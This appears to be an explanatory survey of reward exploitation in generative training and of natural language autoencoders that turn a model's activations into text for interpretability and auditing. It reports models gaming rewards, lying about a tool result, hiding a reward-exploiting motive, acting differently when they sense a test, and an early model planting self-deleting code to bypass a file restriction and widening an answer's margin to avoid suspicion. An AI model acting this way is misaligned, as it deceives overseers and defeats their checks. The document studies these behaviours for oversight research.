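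| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Human-preference model | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| Object detector | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| Both | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| Both, plus distortion reward | 47.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 |

Each reward reduced realism when used alone. Together they raised it slightly, but the distortions remained. The dedicated reward helped more but somewhat reduced aesthetics. GPT-4o's high aesthetics ratings may have been partly due to the exaggerated colours.

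*Flow-GRPO* gives the clearest measurements of a KL penalty's effect. With a detector-based reward for drawing the right objects, the GenEval score rose from 63% to 95% whether or not training included the penalty. Image quality as measured by DeQA, a separate automatic score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. For written signs, the DeQA scores were 3.66 without the penalty and 4.06 with it. The penalty slowed training, and the researchers still saw occasional exploitation.

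The penalty may not be needed for every image. *GARDO* (2025) uses extra reward models to find images whose main score is doubtful, and reports that penalizing only the most doubtful 10% or so was enough to prevent exploitation. Another approach keeps the generator close to real images instead of to an earlier version of itself. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one such method, DDRL, which its developers checked with 10,000 human evaluations.

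Black and colleagues used early stopping instead of a KL penalty. They looked at the generated images and chose the last saved version of the model from before the images began to deteriorate. They cite earlier work suggesting that a penalty may work no better than early stopping. The image results above count against this, because the two versions of *Flow-GRPO* reached the same reward with very different quality. If the penalty only delayed the damage, quality should have been about the same at equal reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods at equal reward because exploitation gets worse as training continues.

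A held-out recognizer, a model that plays no part in training, can show when to stop training. In one test, Black and colleagues used ImageReward to reward pictures and also tracked a separate aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations. RoseTTAFold provided the same kind of check for proteins, more cheaply than laboratory tests. The check is useful only if the held-out model doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

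A model trained on past human preferences is also a fixed recognizer. When *Flow-GRPO* used one as the reward without a KL penalty, image quality did not drop, but different random seeds gave almost the same picture. New human judgments are harder to exploit because people see what the generator currently produces. Shin and colleagues collected new judgments in every round, and a separate set of votes to measure the result.

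*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) keeps training its recognizer, the reward model, against the generator's latest pictures. Both this method and *Flow-GRPO* reached 91% accuracy on written signs, but its pictures won 85.3% of comparisons with *Flow-GRPO*'s on aesthetics. Unlike an inverse model trained jointly with the generator, this reward model is trained to oppose the generator, so training does not reward the two for developing a private code.

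### Which artifacts escape a second recognizer

| Artifact | Second recognizer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written on a picture | Often misled too | Counting the objects |
| Distorted bodies and objects | Usually misses them | Human inspection |
| Monotonous speech | Probably misses it | Listeners or pitch measurements |
| Adversarial protein sequences | Detected most of them | Making the protein |

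Words written in a picture can mislead many models. *QuISE* (2026) reviews experiments in which false labels changed the answers of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and later experiments in which false labels misled vision-language models that write full answers. These models all treat writing in a picture as evidence about its contents. This is often sensible, but it makes a second model of the same kind a weak defence. *WeLM-Image* (2026) instead labels each prompt in advance according to whether text could reasonably appear in the picture. A reward can then penalize the word "six" in a picture of turtles while still allowing it on a birthday card.

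Recognizers miss distorted objects and monotonous speech for a different reason. Most recognizers need to identify an object or a word under many conditions, so they learn to ignore variations in shape or pitch that don't affect its identity. Another recognizer with the same purpose will usually ignore them too, so adding a different kind of measurement, such as one for distortion or pitch, should help more.

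The protein sequences transferred poorly, even though both predictors learned largely from the same public database of structures. The search had adjusted the sequences over hundreds of steps to suit the network that scored them, and a network with a different design responded differently. A second recognizer is most useful against artifacts like these, which depend on the details of one model.

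## Can a round trip turn a model's internal states into readable text?

In 2026, researchers used a round-trip reward to train copies of a language model to describe the original model's internal states in ordinary English. The descriptions helped Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trace odd behaviour to faulty training data. But they leave out a lot, and in a smaller independent version, a simpler tool was better at answering questions chosen in advance.

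A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for each token. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers that reflects the token and the ones before it. The activations determine what the model writes next, but a person can't read them.

Readable descriptions would help with oversight because a model's output doesn't reveal everything it has computed. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. If Claude's activations represent the situation as staged, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, even if its output never mentions this.

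Older tools each have a drawback. A linear probe is a simple classifier that answers one question about an activation, such as whether the text is about sport, and it needs labelled examples for every new question. A sparse autoencoder uses no labels to break an activation into a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary, but someone then has to work out what each feature means. Activation oracles are language models that answer written questions about activations, but their training data comes from cases where researchers already know the answer, for example because an instruction in the prompt determined it.

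### Simulating a neuron from its description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied a round trip to single neurons, whose activity is only one number per token. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, using the explanation to predict its activity on each token of a text. The explanation's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

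Suppose the explanation is "names of months". The simulator predicts high activity on the last word of "The well ran dry in March". If the neuron also responds to "march" in sentences about soldiers, the simulator misses those cases and the correlation falls.

The researchers used this score to judge explanations, not to train GPT-4. They raised scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its explanations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, or to something that has no short description.

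Even explanations with high scores were often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons with the best-rated explanations and found a precision of 0.64, so when an explanation implied that a neuron would be active, it was wrong about a third of the time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same general approach to the features of sparse autoencoders.

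Also in 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a system called a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it as an independent proposal for a design like their natural language autoencoder (NLA). Roger advised them early in their project.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA describes the whole activation at one token, instead of one neuron's behaviour across many texts. It uses three versions of the same language model. The target is the model under study and doesn't change. The verbalizer turns one of the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build and train the system as follows.

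1. They run a large collection of text through the target and record its activations at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. They scale every activation to the same length.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, and insert the activation where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages. It never sees the text that the target was reading.
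3. They build the reconstructor from the target's layers up to the chosen one. It reads the explanation, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
4. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and lists the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
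5. The two models then train together without summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations of each activation, the reconstructor's accuracy supplies the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the better explanations more likely. For the publicly available models, the algorithm was GRPO. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression.

Write h for the activation, z for the explanation, V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor. Both models train to reduce the loss

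L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(z | h),

so the reward for a single explanation is −‖h − R(z)‖², the basic round-trip formula with squared distance. The researchers also apply a logarithm to the reward, originally to limit the influence of a few unusually large activations. They report results as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, its FVE is 0.70.

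The loss doesn't require z to be readable, so readability has to come from the warm start and a KL penalty on the verbalizer. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE rose, as one would expect from hidden encoding. Tests of the finished NLAs found little sign of such encoding.

The warm start also influences what the explanations are about. Its prompt asks Claude what a model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the passage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the question is leading. The explanations keep the style of Claude's summaries throughout training. Those summaries read like reports of a model's thoughts before round-trip training began, so an explanation that reads this way is not in itself evidence that the NLA has found any thoughts.

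Copying is a risk here too. The reconstructor starts as part of the target, so the original text would be an excellent prompt for recreating the activation. The verbalizer can't copy the whole text, because explanations are limited to about 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. But explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from it.

### What training improved, and what it cost

The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the paper. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

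To check whether the text also became more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. They trained NLAs for three Claude models, and scores improved on all five tests. Some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so the warm start had already provided most of its ability on that test. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models, although the models themselves also differed.

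Another experiment tested whether round-trip training teaches a general skill of reading activations. The researchers took verbalizers from different stages of training and fine-tuned them to answer questions about activations, as activation oracles do. These verbalizers did better than a model with no earlier training on activations, but more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and a verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes did best. Training a model to reproduce the words just before the activation was simpler, often worked as well, and took less compute.

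Joint training for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using the NLA is also slow, because each activation requires about 500 tokens. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer than that impractical.

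### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed person whose mother was sleeping in the next room while they were awake at night drinking vodka. The explanation of the model's internal state at the word "next", well before "vodka", already described the text as Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations repeatedly referred to the language of the reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other languages.

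Several independent checks supported this reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that a sparse-autoencoder feature linked to Russia and Moscow also became active at the word "next". The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne".

The explanations led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. A model trained on these would learn to detect subtle signs that an English message came from a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the faulty data can be checked without trusting the NLA.

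In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator-like tool rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer, and they mentioned deception only once it was giving the false report. An attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model affect its output, showed the same early calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this as a case of an NLA suggesting a hypothesis for slower methods to confirm. In the system card's account, however, the attribution graph revealed the mechanism, and the explanations supported the further point that the model registered the report as misleading. The two methods agree, but it is less clear that the NLA supplied the hypothesis.

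### Editing an explanation to change the model

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanations already mentioned a rabbit at the line break.

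The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original). They then added this to the target's activation at the line break,

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

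The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may have made that word more likely without affecting any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the resulting difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. No odd number appeared in the edit, so this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used in choosing its answer. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

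### Does the model represent a test as a test?

Evaluation awareness means that a model represents its situation as a test. Researchers usually detect it when the model writes that it is being tested. To look for awareness that the model doesn't put into words, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated an explanation for each token. A language model graded the explanations, and they counted a response as aware if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

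By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

The 5% threshold is not much above the background rate. Among 50 conversations from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, the method flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true background rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 14%. The method also counts a response as aware if any one of 50 explanations mentions a test, so if the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 explanations, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The rate for SWE-bench Verified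 is far above these levels, but a rate of 6% would not be.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether measured awareness changed as expected when they altered the model's activations. On six evaluations, they added a vector that separates prompts about testing from similar prompts that don't mention it. Measured awareness rose on all six, and it fell when they subtracted the vector. The NLA therefore responds to the vector, but the vector had to pass through the layer the NLA reads, so it would probably have affected the explanations whether or not they reflect what the model believes.

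They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be chance. This doesn't establish how the model interpreted the prompts, because a verbalizer that only recognized exam wording would have produced the same result.

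On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. These remarks filled only a small part of a long response, so the random sample of 50 tokens often missed them. Even explanations of tokens right beside such a remark didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

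One could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. But a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed at the time, and a deceptive model might lie.

### An auditing contest

The most demanding test of NLAs was a game in which an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason.

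The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and use different sets of tools. It won only if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just that the recipes contained chocolate.

Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

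This is a clear advantage over the alternatives, but even the better agents failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had a 13% chance, ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, but in a real audit, someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. When agents could search the early training data, they often found the invented documents in it almost at once, and an NLA didn't help.

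The contest may have been easier than a real audit, where nobody would know in advance which layer to choose. Earlier work had shown at which layer the idea of reward-model bias appeared, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA there. NLAs trained at a later layer produced text that mentioned specific habits but never reward models.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its weights already reflected the same invented documents, although its later training data excluded them. Its mention of the Oxford study may therefore have come from the activation or from its own weights. Either source is useful to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive, but only a mention that came from the activation would show what the target was representing at the time.

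### Use in audits of new models

Anthropic was using the method before the paper appeared in May 2026. In the February system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the verbalizers "activation oracles". By the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it had renamed them to distinguish them from oracles trained on questions with known answers.

That audit used sparse-autoencoder features, which take less compute, to scan large numbers of training transcripts, and the verbalizer to help examine particular episodes. In one, an early version of the model got around a restriction on editing files by planting self-deleting code in a configuration file. In a comment, the model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time.

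In another case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it with a widened margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned cheating and avoiding suspicion, but they added less here because the model had openly written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

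The audit also measured evaluation awareness, which appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated test conversations, usually without any mention in the text. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company, evaluation awareness appeared in 0.3%. A probe trained to detect it agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic found the probe noisy, but there is no way to observe what the model believed, so the disagreement is a reason to doubt both measures.

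### Chalnev's version and linear probes

While the Anthropic team was working on NLAs, Chalnev independently built a similar system, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Chalnev's "cycle-consistent activation oracles" read activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby words, instead of summaries. GRPO then ran for 4,000 steps with four descriptions per activation. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, a measure of how closely their directions match.

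Chalnev first tested whether a description identified its activation. Out of a pool of 1,000 activations, the one closest to the reconstruction was the right one 95.7% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which the topic and a few details of the nearby text could easily supply.

In the second, harder test, GPT-5 read the descriptions and answered yes-or-no questions about the original text, while linear probes answered the same questions directly from the activations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the activation at the last token. Guessing would give about 50%.

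| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Is the person in this biography a man or a woman? | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language is it? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probes did better in every comparison. The descriptions nearly matched them on topic and tense but were no better than chance at identifying language, partly because the system had been trained only on English. A version with multilingual training reached 78.5%.

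The descriptions lost detail in arithmetic too. Chalnev gave Qwen sums such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, the description never included it and tended to mention common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the sum. A probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the description had left out information that was in the activation. Anthropic's NLAs also have trouble with numbers, according to Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead researchers.

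Chalnev's system was much smaller than Anthropic's and had a different warm start, so its scores don't carry over directly. The comparison also somewhat favors the probes, because each was trained on labelled examples of a single question, while a description had to cover everything in 128 tokens. Chalnev concluded that anyone who knows the question in advance should train a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs for cases where nobody knows the question. For example, they had no reason to train a probe to detect whether Opus 4.6 had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian until they read the explanations.

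## Are explanations that pass the round trip true?

Many details in explanations that pass the round trip are false. NLA explanations usually describe the topic of a text correctly, but they also invent names, numbers and quotations, and an invented detail seldom lowers the reconstruction score much. Researchers have found little evidence that released NLAs use a private code, although one developed in every standard training run of a small artificial version. It is much harder to check what the explanations imply about a model's reasoning or beliefs, because there is usually no independent record to compare them with.

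### The developers' own tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden encoding by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor, which would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences or rewriting it to remove contradictions lowered the FVE much more. Both of these rewrites remove information that any reader could see, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the drop from removing contradictions suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor.

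False claims about the text were common, and stayed about as common throughout training even as the FVE rose. To find out which claims were more reliable, the researchers ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

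The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens too. A random invention will probably change from one token to the next, while information in the activations will tend to recur. A mistake caused by assumptions built into the verbalizer could recur too, so repetition supports a claim but doesn't prove it.

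They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one related to the text increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. Both patterns held on average but were too noisy in a single transcript to show which claims were true.

If true claims help more than false ones, we might expect training to make false claims rarer, but the researchers saw no such decline. This may be because the reward is a single score for the whole explanation, so the effects of everything else easily hide the small benefit of one true detail.

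### Changing one detail at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on each detail in an explanation. The experiment used a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary web text. A language model identified the specific claims in each explanation and replaced them one at a time with a different claim, leaving the rest unchanged. A claim counted as grounded if replacing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. The score was a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recovery.

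The original explanations scored 0.84, yet only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These shares depend heavily on the quality of the edits. Another model that Dingeto tried for making the edits often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. The model used for the published figures changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

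The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some information that the activation contains. In a control experiment, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims equally often, the true share would still be only about 7.5%.

Dingeto also changed whole explanations.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
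| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

So the content words together account for almost all of the score, but hardly any single detail affects it. If an explanation of a legal text names the wrong court, dozens of other words still indicate that the text is about law.

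Many of the missing facts may not be in the activation. Linear probes trained on the same activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. If so, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed explanations will have to guess them. In another test of the same NLA, about 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen explanation were false. When a judge picked the most accurate of five explanations, 69% of the claims were still false, so sampling more explanations helps little.

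### Choosing between similar accounts

An overseer may need to know which of two similar accounts is right, for example whether a user asked a chatbot about trademarks or about copyright. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that NLA training does nothing to make explanations better at distinguishing such accounts. The reward compares a reconstruction with one activation and doesn't measure whether the explanation rules out a false alternative.

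To test this, Denamganaï took 40 real conversations with chatbots and used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to explain one activation near the end of each. The reconstructor then turned each explanation and eight alternatives into activations, and the test selected the candidate whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation. This procedure favours the NLA, since a human overseer can't see the real activation and has not trained alongside the verbalizer.

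The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of the time against copies of itself with one claim changed, where guessing would give 50%. Changing two or four claims made little difference.

The size of the reconstruction errors helps explain this. Reconstructions already differ from the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one claim increases that error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that keeps every claim increases it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording an accurate explanation therefore lowers its score more than making one of its claims false.

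The 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. A more serious problem is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's original explanations are true. If an original claim is false, the test compares two false claims and has no right answer. If only a quarter of the original claims were true, as in Dingeto's sample, a reconstructor that always ranked true claims above false ones, and ranked two false claims at random, would score 62.5%. Denamganaï's explanations described a different kind of text and may have been more accurate, but the result is compatible with a reconstructor that distinguishes true claims from false ones quite well.

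The small angles are better evidence of a weak response to truth. Even if a quarter of the claims produced the entire average increase of 0.06 degrees, each would add only about 0.24 degrees to an error of 22 degrees.

### Small differences in mathematics

Small differences also matter to an auditor who wants to follow a calculation. Suppose a problem asks how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, and several versions differ only in the price of a can. The released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B are too imprecise to track such changes reliably. For each, the average activation across the versions is a better guess at any one version's activation than the NLA's reconstruction. Gemma's explanations reflect some of the differences, while Qwen's seem to miss them.

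An explanation can also score well without describing any reasoning that took place. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a competition maths problem and some sample explanations, and it invented new explanations without seeing an activation. A single invented explanation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real one, but the best of ten did about as well.

This means that a good score is no evidence that an explanation's intermediate steps are real, since a model that has read the problem can make up plausible ones. The real verbalizer may still use the activation, though. Sonnet had the advantage of reading the problem, which the verbalizer isn't given, and choosing the best of ten uses the reconstruction score, which depends on the activation.

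The explanations seldom contained a full line of reasoning. Gemma answered the 123 easiest problems without writing out any working and got 45 right. Of the explanations for those 45 answers, 16% resembled a coherent solution, compared with only one of the explanations for the 78 wrong answers. The verbalizer may have been making up steps to fit a problem and an answer it had partly recovered, which would explain the difference because steps leading to a correct answer are easier to invent. The models may also have done little reasoning of this kind, or guessed when a problem was too hard.

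### Identifying a state and explaining it

The claims discussed so far are ones that someone could check against a text or a calculation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is about claims of what an internal state does. In its example, an explanation lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the claim about the model's choice could be missing or wrong without lowering the score.

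Claims about a state's function may still affect the reconstruction, because their words carry associations. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reward then depends on how the words shift the reconstruction, not on whether the claims are true. They interpret the claim-deletion results in the same way. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. True claims may help most only because they are usually closest in meaning to the text.

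Šekrst and Geld contrast this with testing an explanation by changing the model. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas seemed to lead to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this change would probably have had some other effect. A reconstruction score provides no comparable test of a claim about function.

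Researchers can use NLAs in tests of this kind, as in the experiment where changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation led Opus 4.6 to give more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment identified a state that affects the model's choice. But they point out that it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that the same edit might work in all three cases.

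They also argue that outside checks are least available where they matter most for oversight. Researchers can confirm an explanation of an ordinary behaviour in other ways, but nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, and a real model with a hidden goal doesn't come with a description of that goal. They are right about evaluation awareness, but probably too pessimistic about hidden goals. The explanations of Opus 4.6's replies in Russian led researchers to faulty training data, which anyone with access could inspect. An explanation that mentions a hidden goal might similarly lead researchers to suspicious training examples or help them predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

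### A private code in a small artificial world

Dingeto also trained NLAs in a setting where the content of every activation was known exactly. A program generated short stories by filling five slots in a template: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A small language model learned from 120,000 of these stories. Dingeto took the model's activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation could not contain either of those.

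In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation put her at a market with a mirror and said that she went on to paint and found a shell. The explanation still scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" to another word lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing "Mia", the only correct detail, lowered it by 0.01. The reconstructor was relying on false words to recover the activation. "Paint" couldn't have described anything in the activation, because the story had not reached the activity yet.

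To test whether these words formed a private code, Dingeto trained an independent inverse, a second reconstructor not trained on this verbalizer's explanations. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected slots were grounded. With the independent one, only 8% to 23% were, but true claims remained grounded. If the independent reconstructor had just been worse, fewer true claims would have been grounded too. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave almost the same results. Such codes developed in all five standard training runs, across two types of story.

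Tests of released NLAs have found nothing similar. In Anthropic's tests, paraphrasing and translation did little damage. In Denamganaï's tests, a typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the explanation of another conversation, although about one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% of the way. Dingeto's audit found that most false details in a released NLA's explanations don't affect the reconstruction, as they would have to if they carried a code.

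No experiment has changed one condition at a time to find the cause of the difference, but the studies support some explanations more than others.

**The warm start** can't be the whole reason, because Dingeto's artificial NLAs had one too. The examples used in it may matter more. Dingeto's verbalizers learned from descriptions of complete stories, so they always filled all five slots, including the two that the activation had no information about. A verbalizer has nothing true to put in those two slots, so it gives up no accurate information by choosing a word that helps the reconstructor in some other way. Anthropic's verbalizers write freely and can leave out details that the activation doesn't contain, although they often guess anyway.

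Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that gives evidence that the warm start's content matters. They warm-started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on implausible claims and compared it with a standard one. After training, the two had nearly the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard one's. Reconstruction training therefore did very little to replace implausible claims with plausible ones. It even lowered the standard NLA's share of plausible claims, which had been 21% after the warm start.

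**The KL penalty** is a clearer difference. Anthropic's NLAs had one, while Dingeto describes none for the artificial NLAs. Those learned by rejection sampling, in which the verbalizer wrote several explanations and was trained on the ones with the highest scores. A penalty discourages garbled text, but it would probably not have prevented this code. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to all 12 possible places. A verbalizer that always picks the same one for a given activation adds ln 12, or about 2.5 nats, to the KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.01, this lowers the reward by 0.025. If the reward is on the same scale as Dingeto's score, that is much less than the 0.10 or more that a useful false word can add.

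**Scale and variety** probably matter more. The names, places and objects in the stories allow only 2,880 combinations, so a few arbitrary word choices are enough to tell them apart. Activations from ordinary text vary in far more ways, and the verbalizer and reconstructor are both already good at English when training starts. They can therefore convey a lot of information efficiently by describing the subject, whereas they would have to develop a private code word by word.

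False words can still become useful even with real text. Dingeto trained another NLA on Pythia-160M, a small language model that had learned from ordinary text. At the lowest threshold, 48% of the words it reported were grounded, but only 6% were true. These explanations also followed a fixed template, so the template is a plausible cause in both experiments. Only a comparison with an independent inverse could show whether the false words were a private code or just misleading associations.

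The length of training doesn't explain the difference well. The Pythia result came after only two rounds of rejection sampling, while Anthropic's NLAs trained for much longer and the loss from paraphrasing didn't increase. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that long enough training would probably produce hidden encoding.

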